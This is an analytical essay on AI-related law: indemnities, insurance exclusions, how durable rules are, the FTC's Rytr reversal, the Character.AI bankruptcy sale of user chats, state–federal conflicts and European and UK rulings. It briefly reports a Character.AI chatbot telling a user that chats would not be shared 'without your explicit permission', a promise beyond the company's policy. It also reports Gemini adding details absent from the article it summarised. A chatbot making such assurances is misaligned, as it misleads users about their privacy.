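Most companies that use AI did not train it and cannot inspect it, so they ask the supplier to cover their losses if someone sues. Microsoft announced such an indemnity for copyright in September 2023, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic soon offered their own. Microsoft defends a business customer and pays the judgment "as long as the customer used the guardrails and content filters" in the product. This condition works as a rule of conduct because a customer that turns off the filters loses the protection, even though it breaks no law.

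Copyright indemnities are easy for suppliers to offer, partly because plaintiffs have mostly sued the developers. Promises to cover discrimination claims are much harder to get, because the outcome depends on how each employer uses the tool. Contracts also often cap the supplier's liability. An employer that pays $60,000 a year for screening software, under a cap of one year's fees, could recover at most $60,000 of a $2 million bias judgment. The contract matters more because the Supreme Court held in *Northwest Airlines v. Transport Workers Union* (1981) that federal law gives an employer no right to make others share the cost of a Title VII judgment.

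Insurers could cover the rest, but some are withdrawing cover for AI. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for some of its professional and management policies, which applies to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI. Taken literally, it could leave a firm uninsured against a lawsuit over a letter that an employee drafted with a chatbot.

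An exclusion can lead a small firm to stop using an AI tool, even though it does not forbid the tool. Landlords, lenders and large customers often require a business to carry liability insurance, and a small firm that cannot get it for the tool may have to give up the tool or the customer. Other insurers have started to offer AI coverage. In 2025, underwriters at Lloyd's of London began covering losses from faulty chatbots through Armilla, a company that assesses a model before insuring it. If this business grows, insurers may ask firms for bias tests, which no federal agency now requires.

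## How long each kind of rule lasts

A company that buys screening software on a three-year contract has to guess which of today's rules will still apply in the third year. How hard a rule is to undo depends on who can undo it, what step they must take, and how soon they can take it.

| Instrument | Who can undo it, and how | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | The agency withdraws it | The same day |
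| Regulation | The agency repeals it, usually after public comment, or a court strikes it down | Often a year or more |
| Trial court ruling | The judge revises it, or an appeals court reverses it | Any time before final judgment; after that, the loser usually has 30 days to appeal |
| Appeals court precedent | The full court rehears the case, the Supreme Court reverses, or Congress changes the statute | The loser usually has 14 days to ask for rehearing; otherwise years, or never |
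| Consent order | The court or agency that issued it changes it | Within weeks if both sides agree |
| Class settlement | An appeals court rejects it, or the judge later changes its continuing terms | Months for an appeal; after that, rarely |
| Contract | It expires, or the parties end it | On the agreed date, or earlier if the terms allow |
| Statute | The legislature repeals it, or a court strikes it down | The next session at the earliest |

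### The legal steps

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) removed its AI guidance from its website without asking for comments, as the law allowed. Ending a regulation normally takes longer, but in December 2025 the Justice Department repealed disparate-impact rules under Title VI that had stood for almost sixty years. It skipped the comment period because the Administrative Procedure Act exempts rules about federal grants.

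Companies can also challenge old regulations in court. Suits against the federal government face a six-year time limit, and the government argued that the six years began when an agency issued a rule. Corner Post, a North Dakota truck stop that opened in 2018, wanted to challenge a 2011 Federal Reserve rule on the debit-card fees that shops pay. In *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the six years begin when the rule injures the company that sues. A firm founded in 2030 could therefore challenge a regulation from 2015, and after *Loper Bright* the judge would not defer to the agency's reading of the statute. In August 2025 a North Dakota judge struck down the 2011 fee rule but left it in force during an appeal.

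A trial judge can freely revise a ruling, as Judge Bibas did in *Ross*, until the final judgment. After that, the judge needs a specific reason to reopen the case, such as new evidence, and most of those reasons must be raised within a year.

Settling a case does not normally erase an earlier ruling in it. In *U.S. Bancorp v. Bonner Mall* (1994), a lender that had lost in the Ninth Circuit settled after the Supreme Court agreed to hear its appeal, then asked the justices to erase the ruling. They unanimously refused, because the lender had chosen to give up its appeal by settling and because precedents are "not merely the property of private litigants".

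Courts will usually erase a ruling if the loser did not cause the case to end. Suppose the Defense Department lifted its exclusion of Anthropic while the company was still asking the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. Anthropic could then ask the court to erase the panel's ruling so that it would not bind the next supplier. If Anthropic settled instead, the ruling would probably stand. Trial judges in the Ninth Circuit have more freedom to withdraw their own opinions after a settlement, so a developer that loses in San Francisco and then settles can at least ask the judge to do so.

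A party that wants a court to change a consent order must show a significant change in facts or law and propose a modification suited to it. It normally cannot rely on something it foresaw when it signed. The Supreme Court adopted this test in *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992), relaxing a 1932 precedent that required proof of "grievous wrong". Boston officials had agreed in 1979 to build a jail with one prisoner per cell. Ten years later the number of prisoners had outgrown the plan, and the sheriff asked to put two in some cells. The trial judge applied the 1932 precedent and refused.

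SafeRent, the tenant-screening company, could use *Rufo* to seek changes to its settlement if the Supreme Court ended disparate-impact claims in housing before the terms expire in 2029. It could not use *Rufo* merely because a competitor still scores tenants with vouchers, since SafeRent could have foreseen that when it settled in 2024.

Congress can override even the Supreme Court's reading of a statute. In *Wards Cove Packing v. Atonio*, decided in June 1989, the Court made disparate impact harder to prove. Congress reversed most of that ruling in November 1991.

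Contracts usually have an end date, but their effects may outlast it. When a three-year licence for a book expires, the developer has to stop using the files, but it may still have a model trained on them. Whether the developer must retire that model depends on the contract's wording, which the parties usually keep secret.

### Eight dated rules

| Rule | Made | Status in December 2026 | Months |
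|---|---|---|---|
| EEOC guidance on AI and Title VII | May 2023 | Removed January 2025 | 20 |
| Copyright Office policy on AI-assisted works | March 2023 | Standing | 45 so far |
| First *Ross* ruling | September 2023 | Replaced February 2025 | 17 |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) order against Rytr | December 2024 | Set aside December 2025 | 12 |
| Colorado's AI Act | May 2024 | Replaced May 2026, before it took effect | 24 |
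| SafeRent's limits on scoring | November 2024 | Standing until 2029 | 25 so far |
| News Corp's licence to OpenAI | May 2024 | Standing, due to end in 2029 | 31 so far |
| *Zeran v. America Online*, on Section 230 | November 1997 | Standing | 349 so far |

The four rules that ended lasted about 18 months on average. That average is a poor guide to how long AI rules last, because seven of the eight rules are less than four years old, and any of those seven that ended must have ended quickly. The table would look much the same even if half of all such rules were going to last thirty years.

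The sample is also hand-picked, and reversals get more news coverage than guidance that an agency leaves alone. The EEOC and Rytr reversals both followed the change of president in January 2025, so they are closer to one event than two. The table shows that an order meant to last twenty years can end after one, and that guidance can survive a hostile administration for almost two years, but it doesn't show how often either happens.

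### The FTC reverses itself

The FTC approved the Rytr order by three votes to two on 16 December 2024 and set it aside 371 days later. The order had looked more secure than guidance because it was a formal order with a 20-year term, and a breach could lead to penalties.

Melissa Holyoak, one of the two commissioners who dissented, warned in the FTC's *Rytr LLC; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024) that other companies watch settlements and change their behaviour for fear of being next. Within weeks of the final order, a new president made the other dissenter, Andrew Ferguson, chairman.

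In July 2025 the White House told the FTC to review its final orders and, where appropriate, change or drop any that "unduly burden AI innovation". The FTC Act allows the FTC to reopen an order if facts or law have changed, or if the public interest requires it. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* relies on the public interest and identifies no new facts about Rytr. It concludes that the original complaint never described a violation, because Rytr's tool had honest uses and the FTC had not alleged that Rytr knew of any fraud.

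Normally the commission must first send the company an explanation of the planned change and give it 30 days to answer. Rytr waived that step, and the two remaining commissioners, both Republicans, voted to drop the order. Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025) dates the reversal to 22 December 2025 and quotes lawyers at Hogan Lovells saying that in 25 years the commission had reopened decisions on its own initiative only a few times, nearly always to modify them.

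The commission has a reasonable legal argument, but its account of honest use is too generous. The complaint alleged that 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 draft reviews. That is an average of at least eight a day from Rytr's launch of the feature in April 2021 to the complaint in September 2024. Few honest customers have that much to review. The original commission could have used those accounts to investigate what Rytr knew, but it settled instead, which left the order easy to attack.

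No court reviewed the order when the commission imposed it or when it lifted it. The FTC Act lets a company appeal an order that restricts it, but gives no such right to shoppers who benefit from the order, so once Rytr and the commission agreed, no one was left to appeal. A consent order is therefore least secure when the agency changes its mind, since the company will rarely oppose being released from it.

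The reversal was selective. The commission's new order cites its case against DoNotPay, the "robot lawyer" company, as the kind of enforcement it will continue. The commission also left in place a 2024 regulation that bans selling fake reviews. The commissioners, including Ferguson and Holyoak, had adopted that regulation unanimously after public comment, whereas Rytr's ban had passed by a bare majority.

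### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI, the chatbot company that settled with families over harm to their children, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. According to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), it wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims under section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code. In such a sale, the buyer takes the business without most of the old company's debts, and the old company's creditors have to seek payment from the proceeds.

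The assets in the planned auction include private Character.AI chats from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026), some users had discussed self-harm and eating disorders with "therapist" characters.

The company's privacy policy said "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", but its chatbots made broader promises. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that when a user asked whether chats were private, one chatbot answered that it would share nothing "without your explicit permission".

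Bankruptcy law has a rule for this because of Toysmart, an online toy shop that tried to sell its customer list in 2000 after promising never to share it. The FTC sued, and a Disney subsidiary eventually paid $50,000 to have the list destroyed. Since 2005, a bankrupt company whose policy forbids transferring personal data can sell the data only if the sale fits the policy, or if the court has appointed a privacy ombudsman and found that no one had shown the sale would break other laws.

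So the wording of the policy matters a great deal. The Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies calls Character.AI's policy "ambiguous" because parts of it suggest that the company may sell some chats. The office asked for an ombudsman anyway, and by 18 November Oregon's attorney general had announced a court-appointed monitor, according to *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026). A chatbot's improvised assurance is weaker evidence of company policy, though it might support a claim that the company deceived its users.

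Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, the first buyer to come forward for Character.AI's platform, offered $10 million. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) describes the contract signed on 16 November. Character.AI's statements in the contract about user consent, age checks and its dealings with regulators expire when the sale closes. The contract also requires a court order that lets the chats move without asking users again, clears the buyer of liability for past conversations, and imposes no duties the buyer has not accepted.

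On 23 November, 42 attorneys general objected that the buyer would not have to follow the old privacy policy or delete a user's data on request, and could pass the chats to another owner without telling anyone. They also objected that the contract named no parent company or investors. The company then disclosed that Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, was behind the bid, and the next day the judge accepted Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder, according to Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say*.

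The auction improved the terms. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company reported a winning bid of more than $32 million from Smirks and Pangs and said that no accounts or data of users under 18 would be transferred. Disney will pay $20 million for a permanent licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. The court must still approve both sales at a hearing scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

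| Promise or duty | Does it bind the new owner? |
|---|---|
| Children's privacy law and state consumer law | Yes, in everything the new owner does |
| The privacy policy | Only if the court's order or the buyer's own agreement includes it |
| The chatbots' assurances of secrecy | Almost certainly not |
| The 2025 ban on open-ended chats for minors | No, because the company adopted it voluntarily |
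| Compensation for harm from past chats | Normally not; the old company owes it |

After General Motors' bankruptcy, the Second Circuit held in 2016 that the sale order did not protect the new company from some claims over faulty ignition switches, because car owners had not received proper notice of the sale. Parents who learn next year what a chatbot told their child might make a similar argument, although a Delaware court would not have to accept it.

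Character.AI's best defence of the sale is that users want their characters and chat histories to keep working, which requires moving the data with the platform. Asking every user for consent would also be slow, and many would never reply. The genetic-testing company 23andMe made the same point about its 13 million customers when states asked for express consent in its 2025 bankruptcy. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute, several states dropped their opposition after the buyer accepted safeguards, including a permanent right for customers to delete their genetic data.

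A similar condition would suit Character.AI. Smirks and Pangs says it will keep the platform's existing privacy and safety standards. If it means that, a court order requiring it would add little burden. The bid more than tripled, though part of the new price is not cash, even as the final deal left out minors' accounts. This suggests that protecting users does not make the business unsellable.

Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, wants the court to pause the sale until the court knows whether the company had a right to the data used to train its models. Deleting chats would not remove what a model had already learned from them. But a long pause could leave nothing to sell, and then users would lose the service and creditors would lose their money.

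### Is what is easy to make easy to undo?

An agency can publish and withdraw guidance on its own. Companies can do the same with most voluntary commitments, such as Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for minors.

Precedent is the clearest exception. Three judges set the *Zeran* precedent in a single case, with far less effort than a statute takes, but it has lasted 29 years, and a later panel of the same court cannot overrule it. Colorado's AI Act had to pass two chambers and get a governor's signature, yet the legislature replaced it before anyone had to comply.

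A better guide to how long a rule lasts is who has to agree to reverse it. One agency could drop the EEOC's guidance. Ending Rytr's order early without a dispute required two parties to agree, and both wanted to. Ending News Corp's licence early would also require two parties to agree, but neither has much reason to leave while OpenAI wants the articles and News Corp wants the money. Since the D.C. Circuit's ruling against Thaler, the Copyright Office can no longer drop its human-author requirement alone.

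Orders to destroy things do not fit the idea either. The FTC needed only a settlement to make Everalbum delete its face-recognition models. A later commission could set that order aside, as the FTC did with Rytr's, but Everalbum would still have to rebuild the models.

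## Whether the rules agree with one another

A rule that lasts for years is little help to a company if another lasting rule requires something different. Coherence is how consistently courts, agencies, settlements and contracts treat the same conduct. It can fail in three ways, each with its own test.

Courts disagree when they would decide the same facts differently under the same statute. A mother whose daughter died after a platform's algorithm showed the girl a dangerous video can overcome a Section 230 defense in Philadelphia, but a federal judge in San Francisco would probably dismiss the same claim.

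Rules within one field can conflict even for a company in a single place, when following one rule weakens its position under another. For example, an employer in San Francisco can keep its bias tests secret by having lawyers run them, but then it cannot easily use them in court to get the credit that California's regulations offer for testing.

Different areas of law can hold different people responsible for the same AI system. If an assistant writes a false biography, nobody owns the copyright in the text, but the company that runs the assistant may have to compensate the person defamed. If the same assistant rejects a job applicant, the employer is responsible for the result, and the company shares responsibility only if a court treats it as the employer's agent. Such differences are often sensible because the laws have different purposes. Copyright rewards human creativity, while defamation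 law compensates people for harm.

Rules can also differ without conflicting, since two rules conflict only when no single policy can satisfy both. If New York City requires a yearly audit of hiring software and Philadelphia does not, an employer that runs the yearly audit everywhere complies in both cities.

### One assistant in four cities

Suppose a company sells an assistant across the United States. It trained the assistant on 50,000 books that it bought and scanned. The assistant writes text, recommends videos that other people have posted, and ranks job applicants for employers.

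| | Philadelphia | San Francisco | New York | Denver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the books | *Ross* binds federal judges, who can still distinguish a chatbot | Two trial rulings help the company, and neither binds other judges | Undecided, with the OpenAI suits pending | No appeals court ruling |
| Recommending a harmful video | Section 230 probably gives no defence | Section 230 protects the company for now | Protected in federal court, less certain in state court | No clear appeals court ruling on feeds |
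| Ranking applicants | General discrimination law, with the vendor's liability open | The vendor can be liable as an agent | Yearly audit with published results | From January 2027, notices, explanations and human review |

Section 230 probably does not protect the text the assistant writes in any of the four cities, though no appeals court has settled the question. Title VII applies in all four.

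A company cannot choose which circuit's reading of Section 230 applies to it. In *Mallory v. Norfolk Southern* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a Pennsylvania law under which an out-of-state company that registers to do business there agrees to be sued there on any claim. A user injured in Denver could therefore sue a registered company in Philadelphia to get the Third Circuit's reading, and the company would have to ask the judge to move the case.

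The company can comply with nearly all the current rules on books and hiring by following one careful policy. It keeps buying its books and does not use them to build a replacement for a publisher's own product. It audits the ranking software and publishes the results as New York City requires, keeps records for four years as California requires, and gives every applicant the notices and human review that Colorado will require. This policy would no longer be enough if the Second Circuit ruled that training needs a licence.

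The company could apply a single policy to the videos, but it would be expensive. It could switch off its feed and show only videos that users search for, which the Third Circuit hinted it might treat differently. About 7% of Americans live in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, so if the feed earns $40 million a year, spread evenly by population, switching it off in those states costs $2.8 million a year and switching it off everywhere costs all $40 million. Switching it off only in those states would still leave the company open to lawsuits there, because people from other states can also sue in Philadelphia.

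When the company chooses between two ranking models that predict performance equally well, neither choice is certain to be legally safe. It risks a disparate-impact claim if it keeps the model that rejects more Black applicants, and a racial-preference claim if it switches because of the racial gap. Both claims arise under Title VII, a federal law, so moving to another city would not avoid them.

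A loss can also affect a company's later cases more than a win. In *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979), the Supreme Court allowed trial judges to stop a company from rearguing a point that it had fully litigated and lost, even against a new opponent. If a company loses on fair use in New York, authors in Denver can ask their judge to hold it to that result, but a win would not bind them because they had no part in the New York case. Judges should refuse such a request when earlier rulings on the point conflict, but the risk still gives the company reason to plan for the court least favorable to it.

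### Whom an order protects

One judge used to be able to end some disagreements nationwide, at least for a while. In 2025 several trial judges blocked President Trump's order restricting birthright citizenship, and their injunctions covered everyone the order affected. The government asked the justices only to narrow those injunctions, not to decide whether the order was lawful, according to Weil's *Supreme Court Ends Universal Injunctions* (2025).

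In *Trump v. CASA, Inc.* (2025), six US Supreme Court justices sided with the government and held that an injunction protecting people who are not parties to the case probably exceeds the power Congress gave federal courts in the Judiciary Act of 1789 (Notice & Comment, *What Trump v. CASA Means for the Future of Universal Relief*). A judge can still protect a large group if it qualifies as a class, or if the plaintiffs cannot get complete relief otherwise.

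Courts used both routes within a month of the ruling. Chandler, in *Trump v CASA*, reports that a New Hampshire judge certified a nationwide class on 10 July 2025, 13 days after the ruling, and that the Ninth Circuit upheld a universal injunction for a group of states on 23 July.

*CASA* limits who benefits from an order, but a defendant may still have to obey it nationwide. If a publisher proves that the assistant infringes its books, a judge can forbid the company to distribute that model anywhere in the country, because a ban covering only Philadelphia would not stop the harm. Other publishers could not enforce that order.

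The effect is different when a company challenges a state law. If one developer persuades a Denver judge that a Colorado AI statute is unconstitutional, the injunction normally protects only that developer. Its competitors must still comply unless they sue too or belong to a trade group that does. *CASA* therefore adds a new kind of inconsistency, in which a statute binds one company but not its rival. The justices did not decide whether courts may still set aside a federal agency's regulation for everyone, so one lawsuit may remove a regulation for a whole industry.

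### Washington against state AI laws

The Trump administration wants to replace the states' AI rules with a single federal policy. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*, an executive order in December 2025 set up an AI Litigation Task Force at the Justice Department, and a proposed legislative framework followed in March 2026.

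The order does not displace any state law by itself, as JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* notes, so state laws stay in force until someone successfully challenges them. According to Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*, the Commerce Department must first refer a state law to the task force, then the Justice Department must sue and a judge must grant an injunction.

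The task force argues in part that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate commerce between states. The Supreme Court made that argument harder in *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), when it rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs. Nearly all the pork sold in California came from other states, and the justices refused to strike down the law merely because it changed how farmers there worked.

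In Colorado the administration used a different argument. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued on 9 April 2026 to stop the state's AI Act before it took effect. The US Department of Justice intervened, and said in *Justice Department Intervenes in xAI lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* that the act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional disparate impact while exempting some discrimination meant to promote diversity. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* describes the intervention as apparently the government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order.

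Title VII, like Colorado's act, makes employers liable for unintended unequal results, so a judge who fully accepted the equal-protection argument against the act would cast doubt on a federal statute that courts have applied for decades. Colorado's attorney general agreed to a suspension before the act's start date, according to FindKnowDo's *DOJ Seeks to Block Colorado AI Anti-Discrimination Law*. Legislators replaced the act in May. The lawsuit probably added pressure, but the governor had wanted changes since 2024.

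Congress could override state AI laws but has so far declined to. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on those laws from a budget bill. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed overriding state laws for three years instead, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would also override state AI laws, but would give AI companies a federal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. Neither draft had become law by early December 2026.

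### Is the patchwork a defect?

The case for overriding state law appears in the Attorney General's January memo, the US Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), which quotes Trump's complaint about "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes". Set out in full, the argument needs five premises:

1. AI companies sell the same product across the country.
2. States and courts apply different rules to it.
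3. The differences cost money, and small firms feel the cost most.
4. The public gains less from the variety than it pays for it.
5. Federal override would put one rule in place of many.

The opening premise is true of trained models, because a company cannot cheaply rebuild one for each state. It is less true of features such as feeds and hiring tools, which a company can switch off by location.

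The second claim is right, but "50" exaggerates the problem. Many state rules overlap, as the four-city example showed for hiring, and a company that meets the strictest version of a rule will often meet the other versions.

Arithmetic supports the third. Legal advice and audits costing $300,000 a year take 10% of the revenue of a start-up that earns $3 million, but 0.001% for a company that earns $30 billion. Legislators can reduce the problem by exempting small firms while keeping the rule for large ones.

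Direct evidence on the size of the cost is poor. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that technology companies help to fund, estimated in 2022 that 50 state privacy laws would cost businesses $98 billion to $112 billion a year in compliance outside their home states. That estimate assumes every state passes its own law, covers privacy rather than AI, and leaves out the laws' benefits, so it does little to establish the fourth premise.

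The final premise is the weakest. Section 230 and the Copyright Act are already single federal statutes, yet they have produced some of the sharpest disagreements in this field, such as those over recommendations and pirated books. Overriding state law would not resolve them. For hiring, a federal override without a federal replacement would leave Title VII in place and remove some of the protections that states have added. The rules would be more uniform, but a worker in Illinois could reasonably see the change as a loss.

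### What disagreement is good for

Judges have their own argument for tolerating disagreement, called percolation. Several courts consider a question, each sees the others' mistakes, and the Supreme Court eventually chooses among tested answers. The justices relied on this argument in *United States v. Mendoza* (1984) when they refused to extend *Parklane* to the federal government, partly because doing so would hinder the development of law by "freezing the first final decision rendered on a particular legal issue".

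The two California copyright opinions show how this can work. Judge Chhabria could answer Judge Alsup's reasoning, and authors in later suits could learn from both opinions. An early Supreme Court ruling on the *Kadrey* record would have decided the market dilution question with almost no evidence on it.

But percolation depends on appeals, and settlements such as the one in *Bartz* prevent them. The law professors Michael Coenen and Seth Davis argued in *Percolation's Value* (2021) that the benefits of percolation are smaller than lawyers usually assume. The Section 230 cases support their view. The Third Circuit disagreed with the Second in 2024, and two Ninth Circuit judges called for a change in April 2026. Calvert objects that those two judges rely on a centuries-old idea of a publisher to interpret a statute about the internet. More opinions have not brought the courts closer to agreement,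 and users and platforms face different law in different circuits.

Another reply to the patchwork argument is that companies operating nationally follow the strictest rule everywhere, so the disagreement matters little in practice. The best-known version is the law professor Anu Bradford's *The Brussels Effect* (2020), which describes companies that follow European Union rules worldwide. Her theory applies only when running separate versions is impractical or too expensive, a condition people often forget.

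The evidence suggests that a strict local rule is more likely to spread when companies can't easily comply only where it applies. In 2022 Meta turned off some face filters in Illinois and Texas, which have strict laws on biometric data, and kept them elsewhere. When researchers checked 391 employers for compliance with New York City's audit law in 2024, they found audit reports from only 18. Some of the others may have used no covered software, but the result gives no sign that the city's rule was spreading nationally. A training dataset is harder to divide by jurisdiction, so companies are more likely to follow the strictest copyright ruling than the strictest hiring rule.

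### Two November rulings on what a model contains

European courts have faced some of the same questions, and two of them gave different answers within a week. In London, Getty Images sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Getty dropped its main claim, about training, because it lacked evidence that Stability had trained the model in Britain, but still argued that the model was itself an infringing copy that Stability had brought into the country. On 4 November 2025 the High Court rejected that argument because the model did not store Getty's pictures. The judge did find limited trademark infringement where generated images carried Getty's watermarks.

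On 11 November a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of nine songs almost word for word when given simple prompts. The court concluded that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics, that a memorised text is a copy, and that OpenAI was responsible for the output even though users had prompted it. It also held that the European copyright exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large bodies of text, did not cover memorisation.

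The facts explain part of the difference, since the model reproduced the lyrics nearly intact. Neither trial ruling settled the question for other courts. Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, but the appeal will leave some issues open because Getty had dropped its training claim, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

### Dolphins at the EU Court of Justice

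Courts in the European Union can get an answer sooner. A national judge, including a trial judge, can pause a case before deciding it and ask the EU Court of Justice what EU law means. The reply binds every national court that faces the same question.

The first generative AI case to arrive this way is *Like Company v. Google*. Like Company runs Hungarian news sites, one of which reported that a singer wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. When asked for a summary, Google's Gemini chatbot added the dimensions of a pool and critics' objections, neither of which was in the article (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*). The Budapest judge asked four questions, two about training and two about the chatbot's answers.

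The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) summarises the advice that Advocate General Maciej Szpunar gave on 3 November 2026. He recommended that the court refuse the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained on Like Company's articles and training is not an "online use" of a press publication. His advice does not bind the judges, but if they follow it, another top court will have declined to rule on AI training.

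Advocate General Szpunar answered the questions anyway in case the judges disagree. He thinks the text and data mining exception generally permits training, though he warns in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) that some of his views on these hypothetical matters are provisional. The exception lets a developer copy works it can lawfully access unless the owner has reserved the right, so a publisher's objection has a legal effect that it lacks under American fair use.

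Szpunar assesses the chatbot's answers by looking at how the chatbot reached the article and what it did with the text. The copying can be unlawful if the chatbot got around a paywall, or if its answer recognisably reuses so much of the article's expression that the reader no longer needs the original. Anyone may repeat the facts. The dolphin summary would probably be lawful, because much of it did not come from the article.

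The European Copyright Society, a group of scholars, had urged the court to be cautious with this case. The drawback of asking early is that the EU judges may get to set a rule for 27 countries based on one odd summary and no evidence about training. Percolation is supposed to keep courts from ruling on a record like this.

### Did a top court's answer make the law clearer?

Britain's Supreme Court did answer a basic question about AI in February 2026. Emotional Perception AI had applied for a patent on a system that uses a neural network to recommend music and other files likely to produce a similar emotional response. Patent law excludes computer programs "as such". In *Emotional Perception AI Limited v Comptroller General of Patents* (2026), the court held that a neural network is a computer program, but that an invention escapes the exclusion if it uses any physical hardware, however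 ordinary. The decision ended the test that English courts had followed for almost 20 years and brought Britain closer to the European Patent Office's approach.

Almost every AI patent application will now pass that opening test. The harder part is now what the judges called the intermediate step, in which an examiner removes features that contribute nothing to the invention's technical character before asking whether the rest is new and inventive. The justices declined to define this step further because they had not heard detailed argument about it or the views of specialist judges. They sent the application back.

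The UK Intellectual Property Office had to fill the gap. In March 2026 its examiner applied two versions of the step side by side, D Young & Co report. GJE's *Emotional Perception* says a second examination report in May found no inventive step. In July the office published a notice telling examiners how to apply the judgment, *Search and Examination of UK Patent Applications under the Patents Act 1977* (2026). World IP Review's *UKIPO's veto of Emotional Perception patent is 'not good for the economy'* reports that the office has since refused the application, even though the company won in the country's highest court.

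An early case on marine navigation displays shows that the new step is unsettled. According to Lewis Silkin's *Charting a new course* (2026), the officer who heard the applicant's challenge rejected much of the examiner's analysis and took a markedly different approach. Marks & Clerk's *Rewriting the rules* adds that the Supreme Court left open whether Britain's test for an inventive step must change.

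The ruling clarified whether a neural network counts as a program and ended a long-running disagreement with the European Patent Office. But it also replaced a familiar test with an undefined one, which makes it harder for applicants to predict whether they will get a patent. They now have to rely on the national patent office's July notice, and an official there told patent attorneys that the office's practice "will continue to evolve" through later decisions, according to CIPA's *Committee Updates* (2026).
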